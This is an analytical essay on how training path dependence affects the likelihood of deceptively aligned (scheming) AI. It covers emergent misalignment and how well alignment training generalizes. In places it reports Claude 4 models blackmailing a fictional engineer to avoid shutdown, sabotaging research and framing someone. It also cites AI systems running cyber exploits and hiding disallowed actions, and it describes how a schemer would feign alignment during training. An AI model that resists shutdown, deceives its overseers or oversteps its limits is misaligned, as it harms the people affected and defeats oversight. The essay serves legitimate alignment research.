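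Two toy networks, each with a single weight, show when the outcome of training depends on its starting point. If the loss is (*w* − 1)², gradient descent with small steps ends at *w* = 1 wherever it starts. If the loss is (*w*² − 1)², both 1 and −1 give zero loss, and the sign of the starting weight decides between them. If this second network sorts by color at 1 and by shape at −1, predicting which rule it will learn requires knowing the sign of its starting weight.

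For a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly, the order of the data makes no difference. If each rule *h* treats the examples as independent, then after data *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub>

$$P(h \mid D_1, D_2) \propto P(D_1 \mid h)\,P(D_2 \mid h)\,P(h)$$

and swapping the two datasets leaves the product unchanged. Anyone who treats SGD as roughly a draw from a prior is therefore assuming that path dependence is low.

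Hebbar and Hubinger describe path dependence as a cluster of properties that they suspect go together. The two that matter most to developers are whether a model halfway through training resembles the final one, and whether one run resembles another with slightly different settings. A training process can have one of these properties without the other.

| | Halfway model resembles the final one | Halfway model does not |
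|---|---|---|
| Similar runs agree | Developers can learn from an early check or an earlier run | Only an earlier run helps |
| Similar runs differ | Only an early check helps | Neither helps |

"High path dependence" usually refers to the lower left cell and "low path dependence" to the upper right. In his 2022 talk, Hubinger acknowledged that the upper left is also possible. The lower right would be the worst for developers.

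### From a proxy to a long-term goal

Hubinger's argument from simplicity assumes low path dependence. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he also gives an argument for scheming that assumes high path dependence. This second argument compares the routes training could take to a Christ, a Luther or a Pascal, based on how many changes each route requires and how much each change improves performance.

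1. Early in training, the model picks up proxy goals, such as running right in CoinRun.
2. SGD improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time. It is unlikely to perfect the proxies first, because a nearly correct proxy costs very little reward.
3. The model learns that it is in training and what its developers want. It now knows more about the intended goal than its proxies reflect, so connecting that knowledge to its actions would raise its reward.
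4. Making a proxy long-term achieves this with one simple change. A model that wants gold coins forever, and not just in the current episode, can work out that it should do what the developers want now and get its coins later.
5. The model then performs as well as its knowledge allows, whatever its goal is. Training no longer pushes the goal in any direction, apart from minor effects such as weight decay, so the goal stays.

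A Christ requires perfect proxies before step 3, which Hubinger considers very unlikely for a complex task. A Luther needs a pointer to exactly the right thing. Hubinger compares a Luther to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a person. Each error in the pointer lowers the reward until training corrects it. A Pascal that finds out what the developers really want acts on it immediately.

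*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (Xu, 2020) presents an earlier version of this argument, which emphasizes how slowly a nearly correct proxy improves. Suppose that each time a proxy fails, training removes 1% of its remaining failures. Halving the failure rate takes about 1,000 episodes if the proxy fails in 10% of them, but about 100,000 if it fails in 0.1%. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world.

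Developers can correct a proxy goal faster by choosing training episodes where the proxy fails. Xu replied that such episodes would also reward a deceptive model for understanding the intended goal better. This objection applies only once the model can deceive. Before the model understands that it is in training, the same episodes just correct the proxy.

In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both high and low plausible. Since he expects scheming in either case, evidence about path dependence can't refute that prediction by itself, but it changes which of his arguments has to be sound. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but said he was still very worried about future ones.

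### Whether a schemer is close by

Carlsmith finds these arguments fairly worrying but has doubts about nearly every step. The arguments depend on early events in training having lasting effects. If SGD steadily favors one kind of model, it might gradually turn an early schemer into a reward-seeker, which needs less reasoning, or turn a reward-seeker into a schemer, whose goal can be simpler.

He thinks one of the weaker parts of the usual story is the claim that a model will pursue a proxy beyond the episode at all. Curiosity and power are useful in many episodes, but training doesn't reward a model for pursuing them after an episode ends. Developers can also penalize such behavior, and a model that doesn't yet understand its situation will show it openly and get corrected. But developers may not think of every proxy, and they may not know when a model begins to understand its situation.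 A model that has read a great deal about machine learning could be close to that understanding before alignment training starts. Developers also want models to have some long-term concerns. For example, a model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb wouldn't go off for decades.

Another problem with step 4 is that SGD responds only to the effects of tiny changes in the weights. Suppose a model cares about coins in the current episode, and its first chance to defect safely is 1,000 episodes away. Extending its concern to two episodes gives it no reason to cooperate with training, so the change brings no extra reward and SGD doesn't favor it. The benefit appears only when the model's concern extends far enough to include that chance. Training might still get there gradually, for instance if the model gave distant coins a small weight that could grow. Carlsmith considers this a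 relatively strong objection but doesn't rely on it.

Even if SGD can make the change, a schemer may not be the nearest high-reward model. Carlsmith's reason to think it is the nearest is that many goals would motivate scheming, so one of them is probably close to the model's existing goal. But early training also pushes the model toward the intended goal. For example, if the intended goal is to get gold coins in this episode, a model that wants round gold things in this episode may be about as close to that goal as it is to wanting round gold things forever, which could motivate scheming.

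The number of possible schemers matters less if they all require the same difficult change. In Carlsmith's restaurant example, a hundred Chinese restaurants are more likely than ten Mexican ones to include the nearest restaurant, unless the Chinese restaurants are all in one distant neighborhood. Similarly, if extending any goal beyond the episode takes 50 units of work and correcting the proxy takes 20, adding more possible schemers makes no difference.

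This extra work could be large if the model's behavior comes from many tangled habits learned on short episodes. Correcting a slightly wrong idea of honesty would probably take less work.

Carlsmith also points out that Hubinger's three types leave out a model that seeks reward only in the current episode. Such a model would use its knowledge of the training process as fully as a schemer would. This gap looks more serious since the o3 experiments, which found growing sensitivity to the grader. Even if Hubinger is right that SGD will connect the model's knowledge of training to its actions, the result could be a reward-seeker rather than a schemer.

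### Runs that diverge and runs that agree

Some of the evidence for high path dependence comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. As Hubinger recounts in his talk, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* examined many copies that researchers had fine-tuned on the same data. The copies performed almost identically on some tests but very differently on others. Reinforcement learning often varies even more, and the same setup can succeed in one run and learn almost nothing in the next.

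Differences between runs don't prove that early events decided the outcome. If SGD made a random draw from a prior that gave the color rule and the shape rule equal weight, half the runs would learn each rule even if nothing settled the matter until the last moment. To separate the two explanations, researchers could copy each model halfway through training and finish the copies with the remaining data in different orders. Let *Y* be 1 if a run ends with the shape rule and 0 otherwise, and let *M* be the halfway model. The share of the variation that the first half of training settled is

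$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid M])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Suppose half the runs end with each rule. If the halfway models fall into two equal groups, one whose copies learn the shape rule 90% of the time and one whose copies learn it 10% of the time, then *R* is 0.16/0.25, or 64%. If copies of every halfway model split evenly between the rules, *R* is zero. The BERT result is compatible with either value, but it shows that a developer can't always judge one run by another.

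Hubinger's main evidence that the course of training does not decide the outcome is grokking. A network learning an arithmetic task can spend a very long time on poor solutions and then arrive at an exactly correct algorithm. What it learned earlier seems not to matter. But arithmetic has one correct answer for every input, including those outside the training set, while many different goals can produce the same good conduct. Developers might also stop training before this kind of change occurs.

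Commenters on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay cited evidence for and against path dependence. One noted that the induction circuit forms suddenly and at about the same point in training across model sizes and designs, though in that commenter's experience the timing is very sensitive to how the model represents word order. Another pointed to ossification, in which earlier training makes a network less able to adapt to later data. A third argued that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high path dependence, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

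Hebbar and Hubinger also suggest that path dependence could be low because many low-loss paths connect solutions that look very different. Adding a second weight to the toy network shows how this might work. With the loss (*u*² + *v*² − 1)², every point on the unit circle has zero loss, so a network could now move between the solutions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) without making any errors. But the gradient is also zero everywhere on the circle, so plain gradient descent would stay wherever it first arrived. A low-loss path between two trained networks therefore doesn't show that training would follow it. Random noise in SGD or a force such as weight decay would have to move the network along the path.

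### Documents that come before alignment training

Pretraining is the longest stage of a language model's training, and all later training starts from the weights it produces. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested how much the early stages matter by adding one between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. In this added stage, they trained models on invented documents about a model spec, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed.

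This is good evidence that developers can influence how a model generalizes later by changing an earlier stage of training. It isn't yet evidence that the order of training matters, because the two models had been trained on different documents, which could lead even an exact Bayesian learner to different values. A stricter test would be to train another model on the same documents after fine-tuning instead of before.

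The order of training can also matter, either because early training fixes a value that later training can't change or because later training overwrites whatever came before. Both would depart from Bayes' rule, under which the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result, but only lasting early effects would help a developer who wants to instill good values at the start.

### Broad misbehavior from narrow fine-tuning

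Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws. The models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on prompts unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment that was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second control suggests that the apparent reason for writing insecure code matters more than the code itself.

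A preference for short rules could explain why a model trained on bad medical advice gives bad advice on other subjects too. The model could learn to give bad advice everywhere or only on medical questions. Both rules fit the data, but the narrow one needs an extra condition, so the preference favors the broad one unless the training data also include good answers on other subjects.

Two later results fit this explanation. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to the training task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports an attempt to avoid broad misalignment by changing the learning rate schedule. None of the 29 schedules, all tested on one model with one kind of data, improved broad alignment while keeping the training loss as low. In that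 setting at least, changing the course of training didn't produce a narrow solution that fit equally well.

Fine-tuned models tend to give more harmful answers to prompts that are closer to their training data, so "broad" is too simple a description. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations, and gave them 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before the fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the model's internal activity. The average correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73 for the fine-tuned models, compared with only −0.07 for the original models.

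The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well one could predict a single answer. It comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the network layer that gave the best result, although many layers showed the pattern. Open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the three advice datasets, which might explain part of the effect for those datasets but not for insecure code.

The same content also had different effects in different formats. Whether the content was bad advice, odd personal tastes or insecure code, the rate of misalignment was on average 52.5% lower when it was presented as code. Li, Dai and colleagues then compared the direction in each fine-tuned model's internal activity that distinguished misaligned answers from other answers. The directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical, while those for medical advice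 and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its behavior worse. These results count against the idea that any harmful dataset switches on a single general "bad character". They fit better with a collection of habits that spread to similar situations.

How common the effect appears also depends on the test. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common rule that counts an answer as misaligned if another model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The original test had eight questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behavior in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

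*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) bears most directly on whether such changes last. A few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. After removing that difference, the researchers could still misalign and realign models over repeated cycles. In these experiments, the most recent training largely determined how the model behaved, which casts doubt on the idea that good values will last because they came first.

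### Alignment training that carries over

Good behavior can also spread beyond its training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They compared several kinds of additional training for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

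| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data looked much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests. It also did better on a separate, broader audit, where training on the similar dilemmas gave little benefit. The quality of the answers was crucial. The rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

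They attribute the original misbehavior mainly to pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and included almost no cases where the model used tools on its own. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what its pretraining text, including science fiction, had taught it to expect of an AI. Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

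Kutasov and colleagues then checked whether these gains lasted. They trained several versions of a smaller model on different documents and conversations, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned kept their advantage. This is some of the best evidence that the effects of an early intervention can survive later training, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the intervention. The experiment doesn't show that the gains would survive rewards for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

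Later experience at the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. He also says that his team increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. These incidents show that a model can do well on a set of tests and still seriously misbehave elsewhere, though they don't show which part of the training failed to carry over. Kutasov and colleagues' own results were also uneven, so they show that some alignment training carries over widely but not that a typical attempt will. They found their best dataset after trying many variants, and their most obvious approach was one of those that generalized badly. Even after training on the constitution, models gave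 different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

### Which accounts predicted these results

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident, so no theory can take credit for predicting it. A preference for simple rules explains the result well in hindsight, but someone could also have used it to predict a model that was just bad at programming. Which rule is simplest depends on the concepts the model already has, and nobody had measured those in advance.

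The distances that Li, Dai and colleagues calculated come closer to a real prediction, because they depend only on the model before fine-tuning. A developer who knows that the data are harmful can use them to estimate where harmful behavior will spread, but not to find out whether a new dataset will cause harm, which developers would most like to know.

Kutasov and colleagues predicted only some of their results. The success of the advice data surprised them. They then guessed that it worked by teaching ethical reasoning, and correctly expected documents about the constitution to work for similar reasons. They acknowledge that they still don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do. Their prediction about the documents relied on the idea that models fall back on their pretraining, an idea narrower than any of the general theories of generalization.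 Neither the lottery ticket hypothesis nor singular learning theory seems to have predicted any of these results.

Emergent misalignment lends little support to Hubinger's path-based argument, because the misaligned models gave harmful answers to ordinary test questions, whereas a schemer would hide its goal during testing. The results do support his more basic assumption that training can change a model in ways the training data don't show.

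### Early checks, repeated runs and generic priors

High path dependence would make early checks much more valuable. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a method that can confirm a model is answering honestly, but only while the model is fairly weak. If the model's way of answering questions tends to last, developers could check it early and have some confidence in the stronger model. They would still have to show that an early correction changed the model's main way of making decisions, since later training might erase a superficial one. *An Emergent Mirage* gives developers a reason to check again after every later stage of training.

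Judging a model by similar earlier runs would be riskier in that case. A second company could copy a training recipe, change a few details and get a model that scored just as well on ordinary tests but had different goals. Each run would need its own safety tests. But repeating a run could help. If each run independently had a 90% chance of producing a schemer, ten runs would include at least one honest model about 65% of the time, though developers would still have to identify it.

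If path dependence is low in the sense that similar training runs produce similar models, repeating a bad run would produce the same bad model. Developers could then learn a lot about the next model trained the same way by testing one, but any flaw the tests missed would probably appear in all of them. Checking a model halfway through training would also reveal little about the final model if late changes often replaced the circuits that had been examined.

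Arguments from a generic prior, including Hubinger's comparison of objectives by length, work only if path dependence is low and the prior is the right one. The results on pretraining suggest that for later stages of training, the relevant prior is the pretrained model, with its concepts and expectations, and that a count of bits starting from random weights could be badly wrong. If path dependence is high, even an accurate measure of the finished models' simplicity wouldn't be enough to predict the outcome, because one would also need to know which circuits formed first and what they made easier to learn next.

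Path dependence may differ from one kind of training to another. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay suggested treating it as something developers can choose, and their side of the discussion agreed. Developers would want the remaining training to preserve what a half-trained model had learned if they had just confirmed that it answered honestly, but to replace a bad proxy if they had found one.
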